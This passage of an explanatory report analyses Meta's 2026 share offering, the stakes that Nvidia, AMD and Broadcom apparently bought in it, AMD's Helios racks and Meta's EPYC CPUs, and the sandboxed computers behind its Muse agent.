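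The price is just as uncertain, because no Class C share has traded yet. If each were worth half of $625, Meta would need to sell 192 million to raise $60 billion. At half of the price on 20 November, it would need to sell about 214 million. If investors also paid less because Class C shares carry no vote, it would need to sell even more. Meta passed this kind of risk to the buyers in the October forward sale, but in the at-the-market program it keeps the risk until the day of each sale. Its only response to a low price is to wait, which would be difficult if the bills for data centres were already due.

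The chipmakers' indication of interest covered only the October Class A shares. Like anyone else, they could buy Class C shares on the exchange in 2027, but they would be unable to tell whether their money went to Meta or to another shareholder.

### Why the totals differ

Meta enlarged the Class A part of the sale on the night of 26 October, raising the total from $95 billion to $97.5 billion. Earlier reports, such as Deutscher's, give the old total, and some later reports round the new one to $98 billion.

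Meta said in its launch release that it expected to give the underwriters 30 days to buy up to 37.5 million additional depositary shares. If they bought all of them at $50 each, Meta would raise another $1.875 billion before fees, bringing the total to about $99.4 billion.

This is called an over-allotment option. The banks sell more depositary shares than the company has issued, so they owe buyers the extra ones. If the price rises, the banks get the extra shares from the company at the offering price. If it falls, they can buy them more cheaply on the market, which also gives the price some support. The 30 days ended around 25 November. By the 20th, Meta's ordinary shares were 10% below the offering price, so buying on the market would probably have been cheaper. It is unclear whether the banks had already used the option.

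The evidence that the offerings closed on time is indirect. Earnings Feed lists a current report that Meta filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 29 October, the day Meta expected the Class A sale to close. Companies often file the final agreements for an offering in such a report on the closing day, but the filing date doesn't prove that the sale closed.

### What Meta can spend the money on

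Meta presented the sale as a way to pay for AI infrastructure and what it calls personal superintelligence. But the launch release says only that the proceeds from the preferred stock are for "general corporate purposes". This standard phrase covers legal penalties, share buybacks and repayment of debt as well as chips and data centres.

Even a narrower promise would be hard to check, because Meta's cash is interchangeable. Meta could spend the whole $12.5 billion on servers it would have bought anyway, and use its advertising revenue for something else. The better test of its stated purpose is whether its total spending on data centres and equipment rises above what it forecast before it sold any of these shares.

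## How firm and how large are the three purchases?

Nvidia's $3 billion and AMD's $1 billion are announced plans, while Broadcom's $1 billion is inferred from Meta's total. At the offering price of $625, the three amounts would buy 8 million shares. That is a fifth of the Class A shares Meta sold in October, but about 0.3% of the company. The first regular financial reports covering the purchase date are due between December 2026 and February 2027.

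### From "could buy" to "will invest"

Every order in a share offering starts as an indication of interest. Investors tell the banks how many shares they might buy, and they can change their minds until the banks set the price and divide up the shares. The banks can also give an investor fewer shares than it wanted. Companies usually keep the names of these investors private, but Meta named the three suppliers when it launched the sale on Monday 26 October, which may have encouraged others to place orders. That evening, MarketWatch wrote only that the three "could buy" shares.

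Nvidia soon went further, saying in a press release about its work with Meta that it "will invest $3 billion in Meta's equity offering". The release came out at 1:52 a.m. on Tuesday in New York, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta, Locking In Next-Gen Hardware Demand* (2026). It was still Monday in California, which explains why Nvidia's website and the news agencies give different dates. Meta had announced the price of the shares about 50 minutes before the release.

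The timing matters because investors had asked for about five times as many shares as Meta was selling. If the banks had cut every order equally, a $3 billion order would have bought only $600 million of stock. Banks normally tell large investors their allocations once they have set the price, so when Nvidia announced the full $3 billion, it probably already knew how many shares it would get. An investor who accepts an allocation at that stage has agreed to buy and must pay when the offering closes, which Meta expected to happen on Thursday 29 October.

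According to Dina, AMD's announcement on the Tuesday also described a purchase the company was about to make. Some news reports treated the purchases as complete. In *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta*, Kanchwala (2026) wrote that the deal "turns two of Meta's biggest chip suppliers into shareholders". But EconoTimes pointed out within an hour of Nvidia's release that Meta's filing did not confirm Nvidia's purchase.

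Nvidia and AMD very likely completed their purchases. Neither had much reason to announce a purchase and then break an agreement with the banks over a sum it could easily afford. A smaller uncertainty is which security they bought. Both referred to Meta's "equity offering", which also included preferred stock, but the interest Meta disclosed was in Class A shares. The calculations below assume they bought Class A shares at $625.

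### Broadcom's $1 billion

Deutscher calculated Broadcom's figure by subtracting the $4 billion that Nvidia and AMD had announced from the $5 billion in Meta's filing. This works only if the three companies together took exactly $5 billion, and nothing required them to.

If Nvidia first indicated $2.5 billion and then raised its order when Meta enlarged the offering, Broadcom's original indication would have been $1.5 billion. If Broadcom decided not to buy at $625, it would have no shares. One billion dollars is still the best guess for Broadcom's planned purchase, because it makes three round numbers add up to Meta's total, but it is weak evidence of how much Broadcom actually bought.

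Nvidia and AMD gave their figures in releases promoting wider partnerships with Meta. Broadcom may have stayed silent because it had no new partnership to promote, and US companies don't have to announce every investment they make.

### Where proof of the purchases would appear

The quarterly results that Nvidia and AMD published in November cover periods that ended before Meta launched the sale on 26 October, so the balance sheets can't include the shares. Nvidia reported on 17 November for the quarter that ended on 25 October, and AMD reported on 3 November for a quarter that ended in September. Companies describe important later events in the notes to their accounts, but Nvidia and AMD could reasonably have decided that purchases of this size did not need a note.

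Broadcom's accounts may provide the earliest evidence. Its financial year ended on 1 November, three days after the sale was due to close, and it normally reports its year-end results in December. Any Meta shares it bought and still held on 1 November would be in its year-end balance sheet. Nvidia and AMD should publish accounts covering the closing date in February 2027. All three companies could include the shares in a larger total for investments without naming Meta.

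Holdings reports will be more specific. US rules generally require a company with more than $100 million in US-listed shares to list them on Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Nvidia has filed these lists since 2024, and its list for 31 December, due in mid-February, should show how many Meta shares it owns. AMD and Broadcom would normally have to file too if each had bought $1 billion of stock. Investors who own more than 5% of a class of voting shares must disclose their holdings sooner, but 5% of Meta's Class A shares is about 110 million shares, nearly 14 times as many as the three suppliers would hold together.

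If Meta is missing from one of those lists, the chipmaker may have bought the shares and already sold them. None of the three has announced a minimum holding period, and buyers in a public offering can normally sell the next day. But as suppliers to Meta, the three companies may know about its unannounced data-centre plans, and US insider-trading law restricts them from selling on the basis of such knowledge.

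Press reports only partly show who received the shares. The 15 largest allocations came to about $17.5 billion, but the Bloomberg report cited by 杨 did not name the recipients. At most five investors could have received $3 billion or more, so Nvidia was certainly among the 15 if it got its full $3 billion. With $1 billion each, AMD and Broadcom could have been in the group or just outside it.

### The size of the stakes

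| Buyer | Amount | Source of the figure | Shares at $625 | Part of the Class A offering | Part of Meta | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $3 billion | Nvidia's announcement | 4.8 million | 12% | 0.19% | 0.085% |
| AMD | $1 billion | AMD's announcement | 1.6 million | 4% | 0.06% | 0.028% |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | Subtraction | 1.6 million | 4% | 0.06% | 0.028% |
| All three | $5 billion | | 8 million | 20% | 0.31% | 0.14% |

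The ownership percentages are based on roughly 2.57 billion shares, the number implied by Meta's third-quarter earnings. The voting percentages are based on an assumed total of about 5.63 billion votes, calculated from the figures Meta gave for Zuckerberg's holding companies.

The suppliers' $5 billion of purchases looks largest as a fraction of the Class A offering. It is about 13% of the $37.5 billion of stock that Meta priced in October, and 5% of the whole $97.5 billion plan. Orders for the Class A shares came to about $125 billion, and the suppliers placed roughly 4% of them. Real demand was probably lower, because large investors often order more than they want when they expect the banks to cut their orders. Even so, Meta could almost certainly have sold all the shares without its suppliers.

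The sums are also small for the buyers. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, so $3 billion is about four days' profit. It spent $28.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks in the same quarter. Investing in other companies has become routine for Nvidia, which took part in 121 investment rounds in 2026, up from 13 in 2022, according to data from the firm Dealroom cited by Kanchwala.

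AMD's purchase is larger than Nvidia's relative to revenue. AMD had revenue of $13.38 billion in its latest quarter, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026), so $1 billion is about a week's revenue. For Nvidia, $3 billion is less than two and a half days' revenue. But AMD had made a bigger commitment in July, when it said it would invest up to $5 billion in the AI company Anthropic.

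### What influence the shares give

Because Zuckerberg's holding companies have a majority of the votes, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could not change the result of an ordinary shareholder vote even if they voted together. When a controlling shareholder has a personal interest in a deal, companies sometimes ask the other shareholders to approve it. If Meta held such a vote, the three suppliers would have about 0.3% of the votes.

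Neither Meta nor the chipmakers have announced a board seat, a veto or any other special right. All buyers in a public offering receive the same shares, so a special right would need a separate contract. Investors who want special rights usually buy shares privately from the company so that they can negotiate the terms.

US antitrust rules also give the chipmakers a reason to stay passive. A company buying this much voting stock normally has to notify the authorities and wait 30 days. The rules exempt a purchase if the buyer ends up with no more than 10% of the voting stock and does not intend to take part in the other company's basic business decisions. Meta planned to launch and close the sale within four days, so the chipmakers may have relied on this exemption, though they could also have notified the authorities in advance. A buyer that relied on the exemption would risk losing it by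 seeking a board seat.

The stake gives Nvidia a small financial interest in Meta's success, which 24/7 Wall St. argued is why the stake matters. If Meta's share price rose by 10%, Nvidia's holding would gain about $300 million, less than 0.5% of Nvidia's latest quarterly profit. Nvidia can influence Meta far more by deciding how many chips to supply it and when, and it had that influence before it bought any shares.

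If the three suppliers keep their shares until the Class C distribution in January 2027, they will have 8 million shares of each class. They could then sell all of their Class C shares, roughly half the value of their stakes, without losing any votes.

### Share prices and the value of the stakes

Meta's shares fell 1.9% on the Monday and another 1.64% on the Tuesday, but it is hard to tell from these falls how investors saw the chipmakers' involvement. Investors learned of it on Monday along with the much bigger news that Meta planned to sell up to $95 billion of stock. By Tuesday morning, Meta had set the price of the new shares, and a stock often trades close to the price of a large new offering.

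AMD's shares then dropped much further, by 10.88% to $504.80 on Friday 30 October and by another 7.52% to $466.84 on Monday 2 November. Over the two days each share lost almost $100. AMD has roughly 1.6 billion shares, so its market value fell by about $160 billion, or 160 times the amount it planned to invest in Meta. Losing the entire investment would have cost AMD only about 60 cents a share, so the main cause of the fall must have been something else. The fall came just before AMD reported its quarterly results on 3 November.

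Nvidia's $3 billion comes to about 12 cents for each of its roughly 24 billion shares, and Broadcom's $1 billion comes to about 20 cents for each of its just under 5 billion shares. These amounts are too small to stand out from the stocks' ordinary daily movements, so the two companies' share prices are also poor evidence of what investors thought of the purchases.

The stakes themselves lost about a tenth of their value in the first weeks and then recovered, assuming the suppliers bought the full amounts and kept them:

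| Millions of dollars | Cost at $625 | 27 October, at $620 | 20 November, at $560.84 | 30 November, at $630.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3,000 | 2,976 | 2,692 | 3,029 |
| AMD | 1,000 | 992 | 897 | 1,010 |
| Broadcom | 1,000 | 992 | 897 | 1,010 |
| All three | 5,000 | 4,960 | 4,487 | 5,048 |

At the 30 November price, the three companies together had a paper gain of about $48 million, or 1%. US accounting rules generally require companies to include such gains and losses in their quarterly profit even if they sell nothing. Each $10 change in Meta's share price would therefore add or subtract $48 million before tax at Nvidia and $16 million at AMD. After the Class C distribution in January, the figure comparable to $625 is the combined value of one share of each class.

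## What are AMD's Helios racks, and are they working at Meta?

In AMD's October announcement, Lisa Su described the first Helios racks at Meta as "running", although AMD also reported that Meta was still testing them. Both can be true, since a rack has to run to be tested. But by early December there was no public sign that any Helios rack was doing work for Meta's users.

### What is in the rack

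A Helios rack holds 24 sliding trays, 18 with processors and six with network switches. According to AMD, each processor tray has one EPYC "Venice" CPU and four Instinct MI455X GPUs, so a rack has 18 CPUs and 72 GPUs. AMD lists the MI455X under its MI400 series, but its agreements with customers usually call this generation of GPU the MI450.

Constellation Research's *AMD makes case for integrated Helios AI stack with new GPUs, CPUs* reported from the July 2026 launch that a tray is about two inches high and weighs 160 pounds. The 18 processor trays would together weigh about 1.3 tonnes. In a data centre with thousands of racks, some trays will always need replacing. Power, coolant and network lines connect as a tray slides into place, so a technician can replace a faulty tray without rewiring the rack.

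The GPUs communicate over two networks. Within the rack, the switch trays connect every GPU to every other through a single switch. This network uses UALink over Ethernet, which carries direct memory requests between GPUs over Ethernet equipment. Each GPU can read and write the memory of the other 71, so software can treat the whole rack's memory as one pool. An operator can also divide the rack into groups as small as four GPUs for models that don't need all 72.

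For traffic between racks, each GPU can use up to three of AMD's Pensando Vulcano network cards, each carrying 800 gigabits a second. A GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes a second with others in its rack but only 0.6 terabytes a second with the rest of the data centre, so engineers try to keep the parts of a model that exchange the most data in the same rack. Helios also contains a second Pensando chip, Salina. Chips of this type usually take over work such as storage traffic and encryption from the CPU.

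Some of the money from Helios may go to Broadcom, which also bought Meta shares. In December 2025, AMD (2025) announced that the server maker HPE would build Helios racks with switches developed with Broadcom. Glenn K. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputer hardware, says Broadcom and HPE's Juniper networking business designed the switch together. Meta's racks may contain a different switch, because AMD also works with other manufacturers, including Celestica.

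Each GPU has 432 gigabytes of HBM4, fast memory made of stacked chips placed next to the processor. The amount of memory limits how large a model can fit. Its speed often limits how quickly the model can answer, because the GPU has to read much of the model from memory for each small piece of text it produces. A model with a trillion parameters, the internal numbers set during training, takes up 500 gigabytes if each is stored in four bits. That is slightly too much for one GPU but less than 2% of the memory in a rack. Much of the rest can hold data from conversations in progress, so the rack can answer many people at once.

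Each GPU can draw up to 2,500 watts, according to AMD (2026), so the rack's 72 GPUs could draw 180 kilowatts, about as much as 150 American homes use on average. Fans cannot practically remove that much heat from one rack, so liquid flows through cold plates attached to the chips. A data centre needs suitable pipes and a very large power supply before it can install a Helios rack.

### Peak figures and measured performance

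AMD's published figures are maximums. The table combines its specifications for a single GPU with those for a rack. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.

| Peak specification | One MI455X GPU | Helios rack |
|---|---|---|
| Compute with 4-bit numbers | 40.3 petaflops | 2.9 exaflops |
| Compute with 8-bit numbers | 20.1 petaflops | 1.4 exaflops |
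| Compute with 16-bit numbers | 5 petaflops | 0.36 exaflops (72 × 5 petaflops) |
| Memory | 432 gigabytes | 31 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 terabytes a second | 1.67 petabytes a second |
| Links within the rack, both directions | 3.6 terabytes a second | 260 terabytes a second |
| Links to other racks, both directions | 600 gigabytes a second | 43 terabytes a second |

Apart from rounding, every figure for the rack is 72 times the figure for one GPU. The compute figures therefore assume that every arithmetic unit in every GPU is busy all the time. In practice, GPUs spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so an AI model gets only part of the peak compute. The memory capacity is the amount installed in the rack, which doesn't depend on how well the software uses it.

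The headline figure of 2.9 exaflops also applies only to 4-bit numbers, which take less memory and allow faster calculation but are less precise. Companies increasingly use them to run trained models. Training generally needs more precise numbers for at least part of the work, and with 16-bit numbers the peak speed is about an eighth as high.

The new GPU's peak compute with 4-bit numbers is more than four times that of its predecessor, the MI355X, but its memory bandwidth is only 2.91 times as high. The speedup for a model that spends most of its time waiting for memory would therefore probably be closer to three times than four.

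AMD's claims about how fast Helios runs actual models also started as estimates. At the launch in July, AMD (2026) claimed that Helios could produce up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's competing rack. AMD's engineers had modelled how both racks would run Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly available language model, with long inputs of about 32,000 tokens. They also projected the hourly price of the GPUs, so a change in rental prices alone could reverse the result.

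Tech Wire Asia (2026) similarly cautioned that the compute figures for the Helios racks Microsoft is preparing for its Azure cloud were AMD's peak specifications and did not measure how applications performed on Azure.

In the weeks after the Meta announcement, AMD reported "leadership measured inference performance" for the MI455X in a Helios rack. A measurement is better evidence than a modelled estimate, but AMD ran the test itself and had an incentive to choose favourable conditions. No independent benchmark had appeared by early December. Even a good one might be weak evidence of how the racks perform at Meta, because Meta's ranking systems differ greatly from a language model and the company plans to use its own version of the GPU.

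### Meta's rack standard

Helios uses a rack standard called Open Rack Wide. Meta contributed it to the Open Compute Project, a group through which companies share designs for data-centre hardware. Wccftech described the version AMD showed in October 2025 as "double wide", with equipment in the centre and room for servicing along the sides. The processor trays take up about 70–80% of the space.

The extra width gives designers more room for large GPUs, their coolant pipes and the cables between them. A shared specification also lets different manufacturers build racks that fit the same places in a data centre. This makes it easier for a company like Meta, which buys from several chip suppliers, to switch processors. It can also plan floor space, power and cooling before finalising the hardware.

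AMD also benefits. It built Helios to a standard that Meta, one of its largest customers, had written, which reduced the risk that the rack wouldn't suit Meta's buildings. Meta considers itself one of the rack's developers, and in February 2026 it called Helios "a rack that we developed and announced" at the previous year's Open Compute event. The processors are AMD's, and HPE and Broadcom worked on the switch.

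The standard doesn't make the equipment fully interchangeable. Meta could not put an Nvidia tray into a Helios rack and expect it to work with the AMD switches and software, so it is easier to replace a whole rack than to mix the processors inside it.

### Meta's custom GPU

The racks for the first gigawatt of the February agreement are to use a custom AMD Instinct GPU based on the MI450 design and optimised for Meta's workloads. That description omits basic specifications, including how much memory the chip has, how much power it draws and which calculations it performs faster, so AMD's figures for the MI455X are only a rough guide to what Meta will get.

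AMD has already tailored chips within this generation to different uses, with the MI455X for large AI models and the MI430X for scientific computing and government-backed AI projects. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, which the MI455X handles very slowly, at 5 trillion calculations a second. A chip for Meta might similarly give up some abilities that Meta rarely needs in exchange for more memory or lower power use, though this is a guess. AMD has also introduced an MI450X for Helios, but the similar name doesn't prove that it is Meta's chip.

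Meta influenced the design before it placed this order. According to Dina, it was an early design customer for the MI450, and its work with AMD will also shape the later MI500 series. A customer involved this early can ask for changes while they are still fairly cheap. Once production has started, even a small correction to a complex chip can take months.

AMD's October announcement described the Helios racks as installed but said that Meta *will* deploy the custom GPU, which suggests that the custom chip had not yet arrived in quantity. The first racks may therefore contain the standard MI455X, which would let Meta test the cooling, networking and software while it waited for the custom chip. If so, deployment of the first gigawatt had barely begun, even though Helios was reported to be running.

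### From the MI300X to Helios

Meta had years of experience with AMD's GPUs before the first Helios rack arrived. According to AMD's July account of the partnership, it began with the MI300X, which Meta used for live services while the two companies improved the software. Meta then began using the MI350 series for training as well, including for the recommendation and ranking models that its advertising business depends on.

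Customers usually bought those earlier GPUs in separate servers and connected the servers themselves. With Helios, AMD is also responsible for making 72 GPUs work as one machine. A faulty cable or switch can slow a calculation spread across the whole rack, so Meta's good experience with the MI300X is only limited evidence that Helios will be reliable.

Meta's models run on the GPUs through ROCm, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. Most AI developers write models in PyTorch, a framework that originated at Meta. PyTorch divides a model into operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and ROCm supplies small programs, called kernels, that carry out these operations on an AMD GPU. Developers can also write kernels in Triton, a programming language that supports several makes of chip. ROCm also moves data between GPUs when a model spans more than one.

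A model written in PyTorch can often run on AMD's GPUs with few changes, but it may run slowly at first. Engineers then rewrite the kernels for the operations that take the most time, so that they use the chip better. *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作* (杨, 2026) reported that AMD and Meta had done this for recommendation models on the MI350X and had improved PyTorch, Triton and ROCm in the process. Other developers will be able to use the results.

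ABI Research also expected most of the improvements to ROCm's kernels and libraries to carry over to other customers. This makes Meta more valuable to AMD than its orders alone. Customers have often hesitated to leave Nvidia because their software already works well on its chips, and the ROCm problems that Meta's engineers help to fix give them less reason to stay.

AMD also said that its Instinct GPUs supported Muse Spark Open, one of Meta's AI models, from the day of its release, so developers who download the model can run it on AMD hardware without waiting for new software. This doesn't show that Meta itself runs the model on AMD's GPUs, since it could run its own copies on Nvidia's.

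### The agreement for up to 6 gigawatts

The February agreement spreads Meta's purchases over five years, with the first shipments due in the second half of 2026. AMD called it "definitive", which in business usually means a signed contract rather than a plan to negotiate one. Meta also received rights to buy AMD shares, which become usable as it receives the chips.

The contract is for "up to" 6 gigawatts. AMD and Meta have not published a minimum, so the contract could be binding and still allow Meta to buy much less. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that Meta "intends to purchase" as much as 6 gigawatts and treated the later orders as uncertain.

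Press estimates of the value ranged from $60 billion to more than $100 billion, mainly because Su had given the price only as "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt. The lower estimate matches a price of $10 billion per gigawatt, the lowest that phrase allows. SiliconANGLE cited a Wall Street Journal report that the total could exceed $100 billion, or about $17 billion per gigawatt.

The price of a rack offers a rough check on these estimates. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, put it at $5 million to $5.5 million. The price per gigawatt also depends on how much power each rack uses. If a rack used 200 kilowatts, only 20 would be left for everything besides the GPUs when they ran at their limit, so 250 kilowatts, including cooling, is a more cautious assumption. At that level, a gigawatt would power 4,000 racks, which would hold 288,000 GPUs and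 cost $20 billion to $22 billion.

At that price, six gigawatts would cost $120 billion to $132 billion, which fits the higher press estimate better. But the rack price is a press figure and may not match what Meta pays, since a customer ordering thousands of racks can expect a discount. Some of the money may also go to other companies that make parts or assemble the racks, and the later gigawatts will use GPUs that AMD has not yet released. The total could easily be tens of billions of dollars higher or lower.

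AMD's $1 billion investment in Meta would equal the price of roughly 180 to 200 Helios racks at $5 million to $5.5 million each, or less than 5% of the first gigawatt.

It is also uncertain whether AMD can make enough racks. Su warned in February that supply-chain shortages could affect the schedule, according to ABI Research. Meta is also competing with other customers for the same generation of chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Oracle planned to install about 50,000 MI450 GPUs, enough to fill almost 700 racks, starting in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has agreed to use up to 2 gigawatts of these chips, and OpenAI and Microsoft are also customers.

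### Installed, tested or serving users

In the October announcement, Su said Helios was "now running at Meta", but AMD expected a broader deployment only "in the near future". Her statement doesn't necessarily mean that Facebook or the Muse agent was already using the racks. EconoTimes' *AMD Says Meta Is Testing Helios Systems* (2026) noted that AMD gave neither a date for the rollout nor the number of systems.

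Equipment this heavy and power-hungry is hard to install. Installation means that the racks have left the factory and that Meta has a site with the electricity and liquid cooling they need. But a company can install a few racks for its engineers long before it is ready to install thousands.

Engineers usually test the hardware first by running the chips at full load, checking for leaks and overheating, and measuring whether every connection reaches its proper speed. They then run real models and compare the results with those from equipment they trust. They may also disconnect parts to see whether the rest of the system recovers. A rack that performs well for an hour can still fail during a training run that lasts weeks.

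A rack is in production when a company relies on it for everyday work, such as answering users' requests or training models for its apps. AMD said in October that Meta was using Instinct GPUs in production for training, ranking and recommendations. But that work matches what Meta was already doing with the MI300X and MI350 series, and AMD listed Helios separately as under test.

AMD also linked its hardware to the Muse agent, but through its EPYC CPUs. Mark Zuckerberg called AMD "a key partner in building out the compute that's running our frontier models". He did not mention Helios in that sentence, and he could have been referring only to AMD's older GPUs and its CPUs.

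The October news was also a smaller step than it seemed. AMD had already reported in July that Meta had early access to Helios and was testing it, with engineers from both companies working together. Meta was still testing in October, and the clearest progress was that AMD now described racks installed at Meta and expected a wider deployment soon.

The word "production" caused similar confusion at the July launch, when Su said that Helios was in "full production". She was referring to manufacturing, which can run at full speed while customers are still checking whether the racks they have received work.

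It is unclear whether the project is late. In May, AMD said Helios was on track for deployment in the second half of 2026. The first racks reached Meta by October, which fits that schedule, and neither company has announced a delay. But The Stack reported in July that AMD and its partners were preparing to ship Helios at scale in the third quarter, and Meta had not deployed it broadly by the end of that quarter. AMD may have sent larger numbers of racks to other customers first, or Meta may have wanted more time for its custom GPU.

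Microsoft's progress suggests that long testing is normal for the first Helios customers. Microsoft announced its Azure plans for Helios in July. In a newsroom item published between the Meta announcement and early December, AMD said Microsoft was still running "workload validation", which means checking that its software works properly on the racks.

AMD's November results didn't show whether the Helios racks were working at Meta. They covered a quarter that ended before the October announcement, and AMD's total revenue includes sales to many other customers.

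A full gigawatt should be easier to see in AMD's accounts. Even if it brought in only $10 billion, spread evenly over a year, it would add $2.5 billion to revenue each quarter, almost a fifth of AMD's revenue in the September quarter. Meta would need to install about 77 racks a week to reach a gigawatt in a year, assuming each rack uses 250 kilowatts. AMD has not yet announced that Meta has started a deployment on that scale.

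## Why does Meta use millions of AMD's EPYC CPUs?

Meta had millions of EPYC CPUs months before it launched the Muse agent in September 2026, so it must have bought most of them for other work. They most likely handle the ordinary computing behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, such as web services, databases and storage. AI agents also use CPUs. This use is still small at Meta, but it could grow a great deal if Meta offers Muse worldwide.

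### What the "millions" counts

The "millions" of CPUs in AMD's October announcement are ones Meta already had. The figure dates to at least February, when Tech Monitor reported it in its coverage of the GPU agreement. AMD has kept using the same word since, so it is unclear how many CPUs Meta has added.

In July, AMD named four EPYC chips on which it had worked with Meta:

| Chip | EPYC generation | Launch | Most cores in one chip |
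|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | Third | 2021 | 64 |
| Bergamo | Fourth | 2023 | 128 |
| Turin | Fifth | 2024 | 192 |
| Venice | Sixth | 2026 | 256 |

Each core can run its own program. The largest Venice chip has as many cores as four of the largest Milan chips, so the number of chips is a poor guide to how much computing power Meta has. Venice can account for very little of the total, because Meta was still testing it in its labs in July.

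杨's detailed account of the October announcement includes no new CPU order, quantity or price. Meta will receive more EPYC CPUs inside its Helios racks, but not millions. Each rack has 18 CPUs and a gigawatt takes about 4,000 racks, so the full 6 gigawatts would contain about 432,000 CPUs if later racks keep the same proportions.

### One request to an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel near a conference next month. The work passes back and forth between CPUs and GPUs:

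1. A CPU receives the request, looks up the user's calendar and assembles the text that the AI model needs.
2. GPUs run the model. Its output at this stage is an instruction, for example to search a travel website.
3. A CPU opens a web browser in an isolated environment, loads the site and collects the results.
4. GPUs run the model again with those results added. This time the output might be a short program that compares prices and distances.
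5. A CPU runs the program and returns the answer to the model.
6. After more rounds like these, the agent has a hotel to propose. A CPU saves the progress and sends the user a request for approval.

Muse asks for confirmation before it pays for something or sends an email, according to 孙.

The isolated environment, or sandbox, is a computer that the agent can use without access to the rest of the system. If the model writes a faulty program, or a malicious website causes it to run a harmful one, the sandbox limits the damage. It also keeps each user's files separate.

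The browser and the price-comparison program run on CPUs because the last result constantly determines which step such software runs next, and GPUs handle this poorly. Even a CPU core often has to wait for data while running this code, so AMD's chips can keep two sequences of instructions, called threads, ready on each core and work on one while the other waits. Itdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* gives AMD's estimate that this adds 30% to 50% to performance on the Python code that agents write.

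A sandbox also takes up memory while the agent is waiting for the model or the user, so the number of CPUs a company needs depends partly on how many sandboxes it keeps open, even if most are idle.

AMD divides the CPU work of running agents into three jobs. Sandbox CPUs run the agents' tools and code, "host node" CPUs feed data to the GPUs, and general-purpose CPUs run the databases and other services that agents consult. In the hotel example, the calendar would run on a general-purpose server. These are real jobs, though AMD uses the division to sell different chips for each.

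### The computers behind Muse

AMD said in October that EPYC CPUs support the dedicated computing environments behind Muse. *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts* (Roach, 2026) had described these environments a month earlier. Each agent gets two cores and 8 gigabytes of memory on a server with a 128-core Turin chip, and can send commands to Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. In effect, Meta gives each user a small computer in its data centre, so Muse can carry on with a task after the user closes the app.

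At two cores per agent, one of these chips has room for 64 agents, which together need 512 gigabytes of memory. More than 10 million people had set up Muse by October, and about a quarter of them used it every day. Meta would need about 156,000 chips to keep an environment open for all 10 million, or about 39,000 for only the 2.5 million daily users. Cloud companies often count each thread as a core, and if Meta does too, both figures would be halved. Even 156,000 chips is less than 8% of two million, the smallest number that "millions" could mean.

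A worldwide service with a billion permanently open environments of this size would take almost 16 million chips. Meta could manage with far fewer by closing idle environments or letting several agents share a core, since they rarely all need it at once. But Mark Zuckerberg has given Muse's heavy use of computing as one reason for not yet launching it globally. Meta hopes to cut the computing cost of each unit of service to less than a tenth within a year through more efficient models, faster inference and the use of capacity that would otherwise be idle at quiet times. The first two mainly save GPU time, so they would do less to reduce the number of CPUs.

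HardverFokusz.hu's *Az AMD és a Meta elmélyíti MI-partnerségét* (2026) incorrectly reported that the new Helios systems were already serving Muse. Meta was still testing those systems, and the servers that Roach described contain Turin chips, whereas Helios uses Venice chips. The mistake is understandable because Helios racks also contain EPYC CPUs.

### Venice

Venice, the sixth generation of EPYC, uses x86, the instruction set that Intel and AMD processors share, so Meta can run most of its existing server software on it without rewriting the software. The research firm NAND Research calls Venice the first x86 server CPU in volume production on the 2-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures AMD's chips. The term "2-nanometre" refers to a manufacturing generation, not the size of any part. A newer process usually lets a designer fit more circuitry on a chip and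 use less electricity for the same work. Venice also has parts made on an older 6-nanometre process.

The largest model, the EPYC 9996, has 256 cores and can run 512 threads. A smaller family, which AMD calls SP8, has 8 to 128 cores. AMD (2026) estimates that Venice is 1.8 times as fast as Turin on SPECint, a standard set of tests for general computing. Since the top Venice chip has a third more cores than the top Turin, each core would be about 35% faster. Amazon Web Services is previewing cloud servers with Venice and reports AI inference up to 37% faster than on its previous servers, according to a summary on AMD's *Data Center* news page. Cloud customers rent a set number of cores, so Amazon's figure fits the per-core estimate fairly well, although it is a best case and measures a different kind of work.

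AMD's claim that Venice runs the most agents per watt is weaker, because AMD calculated threads per watt instead of measuring how many agents the chips ran. Venice has 512 threads at 400 watts and the top Turin has 384 at 500 watts, which gives Venice a lead of 67%. But AMD changed how it states power between the two generations, so the wattages may not be fully comparable. The British retailer Scan lists Venice chips at up to 600 watts. If a 512-thread chip drew that much, the lead would shrink to 11%.

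Threads also aren't the only limit on the number of agents. With Muse's current allocation, a 256-core Venice could hold 128 agents instead of 64, but only if Meta installed a terabyte of memory with it. AMD warns in a footnote that actual capacity depends on memory, software and the workload.

Meta probably had few Venice chips when AMD announced its investment. In July, Scan expected the largest models to start shipping in the fourth quarter of 2026, while Amir (2026) reported in *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* that the full range would not ship until 2027. AMD's announcement that systems with the larger chips were shipping came only after its October news about Meta.

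The evidence of how well Venice works at Meta comes from AMD, which said in July that early results from Meta's labs "have been promising" and that the two companies were preparing to deploy the chip at scale. AMD gave no measurements. Meta may have found Venice satisfactory in these tests, but AMD's statement doesn't show that Meta had finished them.

AMD also calls Meta a "lead customer" for Venice. The phrase has no fixed definition, but a lead customer typically receives early samples, can ask for design changes and is likely to place a large order soon after launch. AMD says Venice will offer customisation in areas that matter to Meta. Meta doesn't have exclusive use of the chip, since Amazon is already testing it with customers and Oracle plans to offer it too.

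### Verano

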